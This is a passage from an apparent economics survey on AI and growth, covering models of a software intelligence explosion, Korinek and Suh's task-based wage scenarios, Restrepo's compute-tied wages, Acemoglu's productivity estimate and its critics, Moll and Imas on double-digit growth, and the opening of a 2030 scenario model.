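capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

When technology improves by 1 percent, output per unit of computing power rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is set at 0.61. At this value, unlimited AI labour could multiply research about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 percent. Shrinking the share of human-only tasks raises this ceiling, and raising output per unit of computing power supplies the AI labour needed to approach it.

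To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon with an assumption about how many research tasks are long. He assumes task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, so each time the length doubles, the share of tasks longer than that falls by the same proportion. If 71 percent of that share remained after each doubling, two doublings of the time horizon would halve the share of tasks beyond AI's reach. METR's headline figure is based on a 50 percent success rate, which is too low for most work. But the estimate depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on its level, so it would still hold if the horizon for reliable work grew equally fast. A more serious doubt is whether well-defined test tasks represent research, where people often have to decide what the task is.

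The calculation gives returns of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of all simulations. If research were already fully automated and the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold gain would take about 300 years at the low end of the efficiency interval and about three months at the high end.

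Better measurement of the rate of efficiency progress could reduce this uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

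*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and others, similarly distinguishes capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it directly measures how research output responds to each, whereas he derives the responses from a model of tasks. The direct approach needs fewer assumptions but can make less use of historical data. In another 2026 paper, Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, with AI able to reach only up to a certain height. They assume that AI labour is abundant, so efficiency can't be the obstacle in their model. If Tadepalli is right that efficiency is usually the obstacle, their model leaves out the main source of doubt.

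Davidson's estimate of 1.25 and Tadepalli's of 1.07 are both close to the threshold, and Forethought gives even odds that the true value is above it. The data can't yet settle the question. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, also used a standard ideas equation, so its results depend on the same uncertain quantity.

### Computing power and time as bottlenecks

AI researchers need chips to think, to test their ideas and to train new models. Tadepalli's estimate of a 49 percent chance of an explosion covers only the first use. He says his model can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would prevent an explosion, so the estimate assumes that neither shortage prevents one.

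The size of the problem depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If the two have equal weight and the number of experiments is fixed, unlimited AI researchers could at most double the pace of research when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as in the earlier two-task example. With an elasticity of 0.9, they could raise it 512-fold. Davidson's 2023 model also includes computing power for experiments as a possible limit on software progress.

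Better algorithms would relax the limit if they let the same chips run more experiments. This works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less well for ideas whose value appears only at the scale of the newest systems, because testing them takes more computing power as those systems grow.

Past data can't easily settle the matter, because computing power and research effort grew together. If some of the measured software progress came from having more chips for experiments, r was lower for research effort alone, and progress would slow more than expected once hardware stopped growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly attributes METR's trend largely to the exponential growth of computing power between 2019 and 2025. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, it finds that longer time horizons could arrive substantially later than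 extrapolating the trend would suggest. The forecast assumes that software alone doesn't set off an explosion, so it isn't evidence against one.

Time may be a bottleneck even if computing power isn't. Ord defines the generation time as the time between one AI system and the improved system it helps to build. In the equation above, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. If improvement per year is proportional to A × log(A), growth accelerates forever but never becomes infinite. A system at level 10 might reach 100 after one period, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

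He also proves that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, although takeoff can still be extremely fast if the generation time is fixed. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first is twice as capable as the system before it, the second four times as capable as the first, the third eight times as capable as the second, with the multiplier doubling each time. Capability would rise about a thousandfold in the first year and 69 billion-fold in two years, but it would be finite on every date.

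With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the twenty-first doubling would take about three days. Large training runs can take months, and Davidson listed them in 2023 among the things that might slow progress after full automation. He still expected AI far beyond human ability to arrive within a year of AI that could do all cognitive tasks. The doublings could keep shortening only if most of the gains came from changes that don't require training a new model, such as better ways of running an existing one, or if training became much faster.

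## Wages on the way to full automation: Korinek and Suh

The takeoff models estimate when AI could do all cognitive work, but not what people would earn before then. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use a task-based model to study wages during this transition and find that they can collapse well before AI can do every task that people can.

### Tasks ranked by computation

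Korinek and Suh divide work into much smaller tasks than ordinary job descriptions do. O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists teaching economic theory as a single task. Korinek and Suh would split it into recalling the theories, preparing slides, understanding a student's question, grading problem sets and so on. They rank tasks by how hard they are for machines, preferably measured by the computation a machine needs. Arithmetic ranks very low, while walking over uneven ground ranks much higher, even though people do it without effort. In their model, machines can at any time do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially, as computing power has under Moore's Law.

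Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old basic tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what she wants, writes a request, reads the result and judges it, and people did all of these things before language models existed. If this is right, machines that can do the basic tasks can also do a new job as soon as it appears. That would weaken a common reply to fears about automation, which is that technology also creates new tasks for people.

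Much then depends on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit. If it does, the frontier eventually passes that limit and machines can do everything; otherwise, some tasks always remain for humans. The brain's finite computing power is a good reason to expect a limit. But Korinek and Suh also suggest that society might choose never to automate some tasks, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. This makes it more plausible that some human work will always remain, though because of law and custom rather than because machines couldn't do it.

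### Why wages rise and then fall

Automating a task raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but the displaced workers crowd into those tasks, which pushes wages down. The first effect is stronger when machines do few tasks, and the second when they do many.

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, machines do a fraction m of all tasks, and each worker has K units of capital, then per worker

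output = A / (m²/K + (1 − m)²)

wage = (1 − m)² × output² / A.

A is the level of technology, which is 1 in the table. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. The formulas hold as long as a worker earns more than a unit of capital.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 4 units of capital per worker | Wage with 8 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.51 | 1.54 |
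| 40% | 2.25 | 2.49 |
| 60% | 2.56 | 3.81 |
| 70% | 1.99 | 3.93 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With four units of capital, the wage peaks at about 2.6 when machines do 55 percent of tasks. At 80 percent, the wage is back to 1, although output is five times as high as without machines. A fifth of the tasks still need people, but so many workers are available for them that a worker earns no more than a machine. If automation goes further, some workers return to automated tasks and compete with machines directly.

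The wage reaches this floor when machines do K/(1 + K) of the tasks, whatever the elasticity. Weak links can limit economic growth, but they don't delay this point. They can raise wages before it and make the fall steeper. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with an elasticity of 0.2 and ten units of capital per worker, wages fall by about 85 percent as the share of tasks done by machines rises from 83 to 91 percent.

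More capital can restore wages. At 80 percent automation, doubling capital from four to eight units raises the wage from 1 to 2.78, because the additional machines make human work scarce again. Once automation is complete, adding capital no longer raises wages, because a worker earns exactly as much as one unit of capital, however much capital there is.

### The race between automation and capital

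Automation raises the return on capital, which encourages the investment that supports wages. Korinek and Suh prove that, under standard assumptions about saving, wages stay between two paths. Capital never grows on the lower path and adjusts immediately on the upper one. Wages on the upper path rise until machines can do the last task, then drop to the lower path, so no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing if automation becomes complete.

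If task complexity has no limit, the outcome for wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. Korinek and Suh assume a Pareto distribution of complexity, so machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. That fraction is smaller if the automation frontier moves slowly or if there are many very hard tasks. This is why they can give two different conditions for ever-rising wages in abstracts from the same month, slow automation in the NBER version and a thick tail of hard tasks in the other. With their parameters, the long-run results are as follows.

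| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse to the floor |

Faster automation makes wages grow faster until the automation rate reaches 9 percent. Above that rate, capital can't keep up with automation. The paper says that labour's share of income approaches 100 percent when the rate is between 9 and 18 percent, but this must be a slip. In that range, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year and wages grow more slowly, so labour's share approaches zero even though wages keep rising.

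These thresholds depend heavily on how much people save. When machines do nearly everything, capital grows at

(saving rate × A) − depreciation rate.

Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent a year. Capital grows by 18 percent a year only because households in the model end up saving 56 percent of output. If they saved 25 percent, capital would grow by 2.5 percent a year, and wages would collapse once machines took over more than 2.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

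### The four simulations

The simulations begin with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per worker. Korinek and Suh chose these values to reproduce a labour share of 66 percent, so the 61 percent isn't a measurement of how much work machines do today. The dates for AGI come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek described the first three scenarios in his 2023 article, and the 2024 paper adds the fourth.

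| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grows by about 2 percent a year | Grow almost as fast as output |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Growth rises to 18 percent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Growth takes off earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
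| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Grows as capital accumulates | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

The parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4 and a floor of 0.5, so a collapse cuts wages by about 64 percent. In the five-year scenario, people are still needed for roughly 16 percent of tasks when wages collapse.

The average person would still become rich, because the model has a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. As in Hanson's scenario, people who own little would not share in this wealth. The first years of the fourth scenario look much like those of the five-year scenario, so a government would have trouble telling whether workers needed several years of support or a permanent replacement for their wages.

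In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes that the path of wages depends on how complex human tasks are and how fast AI improves. Korinek and colleagues use the simulations as a benchmark for the most extreme scenario in their 2026 model.

Korinek and Suh also relax the assumption that all workers are alike. If people differ in the hardest task they can do, their wages collapse at different times. The shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead. Workers with the most valuable training lose the most.

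Another version allows for a shortage of chips. If AI suddenly becomes able to do a group of tasks but nobody has built the computers to run it, people continue to do those tasks. Wages fall as companies add computers, until no people are left in those tasks. After that, more computers raise wages again. Owners of computers earn very high returns at first, but these fall to the ordinary return on capital as companies add more computers.

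### Scarce resources, automated research and reserved jobs

The main model assumes that people can build as much capital as they like. Korinek and Suh test this assumption by adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which earns 10 percent of income. Chips and chip factories don't count as fixed, because people can build more of them. With this resource included, wages under the business-as-usual pace of automation peak after about 10 years and reach the floor after 25.

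The scarce resource makes each additional machine less valuable, so people eventually stop adding to the capital stock while automation continues. In the long run, a worker and a machine each earn only 0.14 a year, compared with a floor of 0.5 in the main model. That is enough to cover a machine's wear and compensate savers for waiting. The result is pessimistic partly because automation is the only technical progress in the simulation. Land has been scarce throughout the industrial era, but wages rose anyway because technology improved.

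Automating research, by contrast, can raise wages. Korinek and Suh let machines take over tasks in research as well as production, which can lead to a singularity under conditions like those in the growth models. The wage floor equals A, the level of technology, so even workers whose pay has collapsed gain when technology improves. In their simulation, wages grow faster and faster while labour's share of income falls. They expect fixed resources to limit this growth eventually, but they don't include both automated research and fixed resources in one model.

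Society could also reserve some jobs for people even though machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". If 5 percent of tasks are reserved permanently and machines do the rest, wages under the paper's parameters eventually settle at about 35 times their starting level, once capital reaches about 360 units per worker. If no tasks are reserved, wages fall by 64 percent. The difference is large because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the reserved tasks become a bottleneck.

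Jobs reserved for humans may not stay that way. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people. And if a robot priest were indistinguishable from a human one, a congregation might not know that a robot had the job.

A government could instead slow automation down. Wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. In the 20-year scenario, a government aiming for this doesn't need to act until year 14. After that, slower automation makes wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

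Slowing automation would make the model's single household worse off, since it would lose more as an owner than it gained as a worker. The case for the policy therefore depends on ownership being unequal, and on taxes and transfers being a poor way to correct that inequality.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo's chapter for the NBER volume on transformative AI, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), is more optimistic about total wages. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the world's computing power grows without limit.

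He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. Food and energy production are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. His examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges.

Machines eventually do every type of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If people instead specialized in some essential tasks and machines in others, as comparative advantage might suggest, the machines' output would keep growing while the people's stayed fixed, and the economy would be short of whatever people produced. The economy can grow faster by using machines for every bottleneck.

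Once this happens, a worker's pay depends on how much computing power she saves. If replacing an hour of an engineer's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods, she earns $40 an hour. Firms would use computers instead if she asked for more, and would compete to hire her if she asked for less. People who do supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate their work too.

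Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with output. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. He puts the total for all the world's computers at 10²¹, based on an estimate from early 2023, which is equivalent to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he cites 10⁵⁴ as a possible long-run total, at which human work would be a negligible share of the economy.

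In Hanson's 2001 model, wages keep falling along with computer prices. The weights on labour, computers and other capital in that model add up to 0.77, so doubling all three less than doubles output. Restrepo assumes that doubling computing power and labour together doubles output. Wages and the value of a unit of computing power then settle at constant levels instead of falling towards zero.

Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch, even though some people might insist on a human therapist or doctor. He imagines a therapist program that knows its patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still prefer a person. His argument is plausible for medical results, but less so where the point of a service is that another person chose to provide it.

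Restrepo also argues that workers can't earn less in total than they did before AGI. If they did, some of them could form a zone without AGI and produce things the old way. They would earn their old wages there, which would be more than their work added to the economy outside. Total output would then rise, but in an efficient market, just moving workers around can't raise output, so total wages can't have fallen.

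### Why wages collapse in one model and not the other

Korinek and Suh's results don't contradict this argument, because the two models start from different economies. In Korinek and Suh's model, with A at 0.5, a worker with no machines earns 0.5. Wages collapse from 1.4 to that same level, and they had reached 1.4 only because workers had machines to work with. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computers, and his model has no other capital, so workers there already earn only what they would without machines.

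Suppose some of Korinek and Suh's workers formed a zone without AGI after full automation. To produce about 2.14 a year each, they would need the same 4.6 machines per worker as at the start. Renting those machines used to cost about 0.73 per worker. But each machine can now earn 0.5 a year outside the zone, so renting 4.6 of them would cost 2.3, more than the worker's entire output. The most a worker could earn would be 0.5, by working without machines.

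Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for finite resources such as land. He adds that the combined total of wages and returns to those resources would still rise, though this wouldn't help workers who own no land. Korinek and Suh's assumption seems closer to reality, since workers today depend on land, electricity and equipment that AI companies might also want. But they treat all capital as interchangeable, which probably overstates the problem. Nobody can turn a sewing machine into a data centre, so rents on some existing equipment might rise very little.

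In Restrepo's model, the path of wages also depends on whether computing power or algorithms limit automation. If computing power is scarce during the transition, firms automate each task only once they have enough computing power to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the right algorithms arrive late, people with skills that machines still lack can earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as an algorithm can do the last of their tasks. This loss resembles the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model and can make total wages drop suddenly, though not below their level before AGI.

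Korinek and Suh are more optimistic than Restrepo about a world in which hard tasks never run out, because in their model wages can rise for ever if automation is slow enough. Restrepo's model rules this out because it has a fixed list of types of work, each with a finite computing cost, and the highest of these costs limits pay. Wages could exceed this limit if the law reserved essential work for people. If the reserved work were supplementary, as Restrepo suggests judging might be, the law would keep people employed but wouldn't make their wages grow with the economy.

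Technical progress can raise the limit. Restrepo extends his model to include automated science, and his equations imply that wages then grow at the same rate as technology. That rate is the growth rate of computing power divided by a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is 3.1 in the Bloom estimate. If computing power grew by 20 percent a year, technology and wages would each grow by about 6.5 percent and output by about 26.5 percent. Wages would double roughly every 11 years, while labour's share of income would still approach zero.

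## The case for modest growth: Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

Restrepo, Korinek and Suh model the economy up to the point where machines can do nearly everything. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who developed this kind of task-based model with Restrepo, used it to estimate how much AI will add to American productivity within ten years. Acemoglu (2024), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, put the total gain at no more than 0.66 percent, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Goldman Sachs had predicted a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year.

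### Hulten's theorem

His estimate uses a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in TFP = share of GDP affected × cost saving there

Suppose road haulage is 5 percent of the economy and better software cuts its costs by 20 percent. The economy can then produce what it did before with 1 percent fewer resources. This saving doesn't depend on whether the software replaces drivers or helps them, or on how easily customers can switch to rail. In a competitive market, prices already reflect what a little more of each service is worth, so shifting workers and spending after a small change adds almost nothing to the saving.

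The theorem is only a rough guide for large changes, because their effect also depends on the elasticity of substitution. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, total output would rise by only 20 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5 and workers can move between industries, output rises by about 13 percent, because people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever has become cheap. The rise reaches 20 percent if the elasticity is 2.

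The theorem also gives a change in the level of productivity. Once every firm that can profit from AI has adopted it, the extra growth ends, unless AI keeps improving or spreads to new tasks.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of 19,265 tasks, weighted by pay |
| Share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably give to AI within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
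| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | Two experiments with language models |
| Labour's share of costs in the exposed industries | 53.5% | American national accounts |

The first two inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6 percent of GDP. The last two imply that it will cut costs there by 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.66 percent.

Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI, together with software that developers could soon build around it, could affect more than half of the task's activities. The 23 percent figure comes from researchers who compared the cost of computer vision systems with the wages those systems would save. Acemoglu applies that figure to every kind of AI because he has no better source, and he admits this is "not an innocuous step".

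Acemoglu estimates the saving in labour costs by averaging two results. People given ChatGPT finished short writing tasks in 40 percent less time, and customer service workers with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive. These figures aren't on the same scale, since taking 40 percent less time means producing 67 percent more per hour. The average is 26 percent when both are measured as time saved and 40 percent when both are measured as extra output per hour. The final estimate is 0.64 percent with the first average and about 1 percent with the second.

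Acemoglu's own checks move his estimate by similar amounts. If he adds an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, the gain is 0.89 percent. If the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, firms can profitably automate 30 percent of exposed tasks and the gain is about 0.9 percent. An April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain at 0.71 percent. It differs from the later estimate because it used a labour share of 57 percent instead of 53.5.

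Acemoglu then lowers the estimate because the experiments tested tasks that AI can learn easily. In an easy task, such as boiling an egg, a simple rule links actions to results, and it is clear whether the result is good. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because it has many possible causes and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. An AI that learns from doctors' decisions instead will tend to perform like an average doctor. Acemoglu classifies 27 percent of exposed work as hard and guesses that AI saves only 7 percent of labour costs there, which reduces the estimated gain to 0.53 percent.

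GDP would rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity attracts investment. If capital grows in step with output, GDP rises by 0.93 percent with hard tasks included and 1.16 percent without them. A fuller model of investment raises these figures to 1.4 and 1.56 percent, but people have to give up some consumption to pay for the extra machines. Some of the gain might not make people better off. In an experiment Acemoglu cites, students valued a month of TikTok or Instagram at $53 on average while their friends were using it, yet would have paid $19 to get everyone, themselves included, off the platform. If AI added 2 percent to GDP through products like these, he calculates that welfare would fall by 0.72 percent.

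Acemoglu calls 0.66 percent an upper bound because small firms adopt technology slowly and reorganising work is expensive. But it bounds only the effects he includes. He leaves out useful new tasks and faster scientific progress, which he didn't expect to matter much within ten years. He also leaves out improvements to machines in tasks they already do, because he argues that language models affect different tasks from earlier machines. That argument doesn't cover a task that AI takes over in the second year and does far more cheaply by the tenth. Jones and Tonetti find that most of the benefit comes from this later improvement. A firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing, and the gain comes as the machine improves.

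### Aghion and Bunel's inputs

Philippe Aghion, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Benjamin and Charles Jones, used the same formula with Simon Bunel of the Banque de France. Their paper *AI and Growth* (2024) estimated a TFP gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison updated in November 2026, lists the inputs to both estimates and to the 2030 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which use a similar formula. The last column of the table below starts from Acemoglu's estimate and changes one input at a time.

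| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

The exposed share is the input that matters most and the one Aghion and Bunel support least well. Their 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and they acknowledge that it isn't a share of GDP. A job can depend on an ability that AI has even if AI speeds up only part of the work. The 40 percent saving comes from experiments on tasks that suited AI well, so applying it to 60 percent of the economy probably overstates the gain.

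The critics have a stronger case on profitability. Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent, the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate, assumes that using AI will cost as much in ten years as it does now. If costs instead fall by 22 percent a year, the rate at which the price of computation had been falling, the same computer vision study implies that about half of the exposed tasks become profitable. Acemoglu replies that firms also have to pay for data and programming, not just chips. Those costs are a good reason to expect a share below 50 percent, but they don't justify keeping the estimate at 23 percent.

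The higher labour saving comes partly from including the programming experiment, which Acemoglu had excluded as too narrow, and partly from using later months of the customer service study, where the workers' gain rose from 14 percent in the first month to about 25 percent after three. Combining Acemoglu's exposed share with the other three inputs from Aghion and Bunel gives 2.3 percent over the decade. This is more than three times Acemoglu's estimate, but only about a quarter of a point a year.

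Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from past technology booms, without using the formula. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s, when factories had reorganised around electricity. In the United States, computers and the internet raised it from 1.4 to 2.2 percent between 1996 and 2007. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year. Both booms ended after about a decade. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare a technology with such a temporary effect to the light bulb, which stopped adding to growth once everyone had one. They consider it a crucial open question whether AI will have a longer-lasting effect by improving research.

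### What has happened to the inputs since 2024

Acemoglu's total has held up better than the inputs behind it. The labour share is uncontroversial, but his figure for profitable tasks was out of date almost at once because it ignored falling costs. His ratings of exposed tasks date from the time of GPT-4, and METR's time horizon has grown much longer since then, so the exposed share is probably too low as well. This progress weakens his claim that AI needs a simple rule to learn from. But it doesn't test his claim that AI does poorly where nobody can tell whether a result is good, because most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check.

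Acemoglu's doubts about adoption rested partly on an estimate that fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. Adoption has since risen far above that level, although much of it is shallow. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites a survey in which about a third of companies had begun to scale up their AI programmes and most were still experimenting or running pilots. When the Clark Center asked leading American economists whether AI would substantially raise growth, 46 percent agreed that it would, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed.

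Data on actual use point to larger savings than the early experiments did. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied the same accounting framework to records of Claude use and obtained a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. But people bring Claude the tasks it does well, so we can't assume similar savings on the rest of their work. And a lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still wait just as long for the client to read it.

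AI's effect on the whole economy is still small. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America put it at 0.1 percent in May 2026, though the bank thought it could become ten times as large. That figure is close to the gain of about 0.13 percent that Acemoglu's estimate implies after two years. But it is also consistent with a slow start to much larger gains, since electricity took about thirty years to show up in productivity.

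Spending on AI has had a more visible effect. The IMF (2026) reports that American investment in information-processing equipment and software grew by 16.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. Spending on building AI counts towards GDP whether or not the systems ever make anyone more productive. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, put this investment at $380 billion in 2025 and about twice as much in 2026. They infer that investors expect far more growth than Acemoglu does. Investors have been wrong about new technologies before, so their spending is only weak evidence of what AI will do.

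### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who leads AGI economics at Google DeepMind, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but doubt that output will do the same. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years and call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. Their baseline would still add more to output in one year than Acemoglu expects AI to add in ten.

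They recommend thinking about how much richer people will be before turning to growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. A slow start would require faster growth later. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for output to double in 15.

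Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour. They argue that this would happen in reality only if five assumptions all held, the first being fast automation across the whole economy. Software can spread in weeks, but a hospital or a building firm has to reorganise its work and buy equipment. One could reply that automation needn't go very far. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in its GATE model growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. The result surprised the researchers, who consider some of the model's output too aggressive.

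People must also keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheaper. Under Hulten's theorem, each year's gain depends on that year's shares of spending. Suppose productivity grows by 20 percent a year in half of the economy and not at all in the other half. At first this adds about 10 points to growth. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the improving half makes up only 29 percent of spending after ten years, and its contribution falls below 6 points, then below 3 after twenty years. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, whose value depends on a person providing them. In the podcast *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Imas also names the relational sector as a candidate for what stays scarce.

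This is the weak-links argument again, and it fails if AI keeps taking over the tasks that spending shifts to. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that the model Jones and Tonetti use to make the argument contains nothing specific to AI, so their results are unlikely to change optimists' minds.

The third assumption is that someone buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. If most income goes to a few owners who already have all they want, firms may see little reason to expand. The owners could instead invest their income in more machines, which would produce the fastest growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself, and finds that it could double in about a year. That is the maximum rate, for an economy that concentrates production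 in the industries most useful for its own expansion. Growth that fast would also require people to want an economy devoted to building machines.

Fourth, AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy too much economic output. This seems the easiest assumption to satisfy. Attacks that destroyed 3 percent of output every year would reduce growth only in the first year, because the loss would then stay the same share of output. Attacks would reduce growth for longer only if that share kept rising or if they frightened firms into using AI less.

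The fifth assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology itself grow explosively. The returns to automated software research are too uncertain to say whether it will. But it isn't clear that double-digit growth requires this, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* derives its doubling time without assuming any technological improvement beyond full automation. If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 17 percent. But they aren't independent. AI good enough to transform research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, which makes the joint probability higher.

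Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies extrapolate from what they see around them to the rest of the economy, or are misled by the elegance of growth theory's mathematics. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that economists and technologists stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, perhaps because both groups start from different beliefs about how the world changes, not just about AI.

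Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count, and the odds are four to one against growth that high. Losing would refute their view, but winning would be little evidence about whether growth could reach 10 percent, because they would win even if output per person grew by 11 percent a year from 2027 to 2033 and more than doubled.

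## Three paths to 2030: the Anthropic Institute model

Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity and the estimates ten times as large differ mainly because they use different values for a few inputs, such as how much work AI can do and how widely firms will use it. Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, built a model in which anyone can change such inputs and see the projected effect on the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, the research arm of an AI developer, published their paper in September 2026 with an interactive version.

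Anthropic sells AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made strong claims about AI's economic effects. Albergotti's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (2025) reports Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* adds his warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent, and Moll and Imas cite his suggestion that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. The paper's extreme scenario comes close to all of these claims. But the authors attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they publish their equations and values so readers can check the results.

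### The inputs and where they come from

The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4 percent of American workers. AI directly affects only this group's tasks, and it affects all other occupations, such as construction and cooking, only through the rest of the economy. The split is coarse. Registered nurses belong to the cognitive group because it includes healthcare practitioners, yet Anthropic's web page for the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced programmers might move into.

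| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% | Ratings of what language models could do |
| Diffusion: how much of that work people actually do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | Assumption, starting from surveys of firms |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Workplace trials and leading firms, then assumption |
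| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | Records of Claude use, then assumption |
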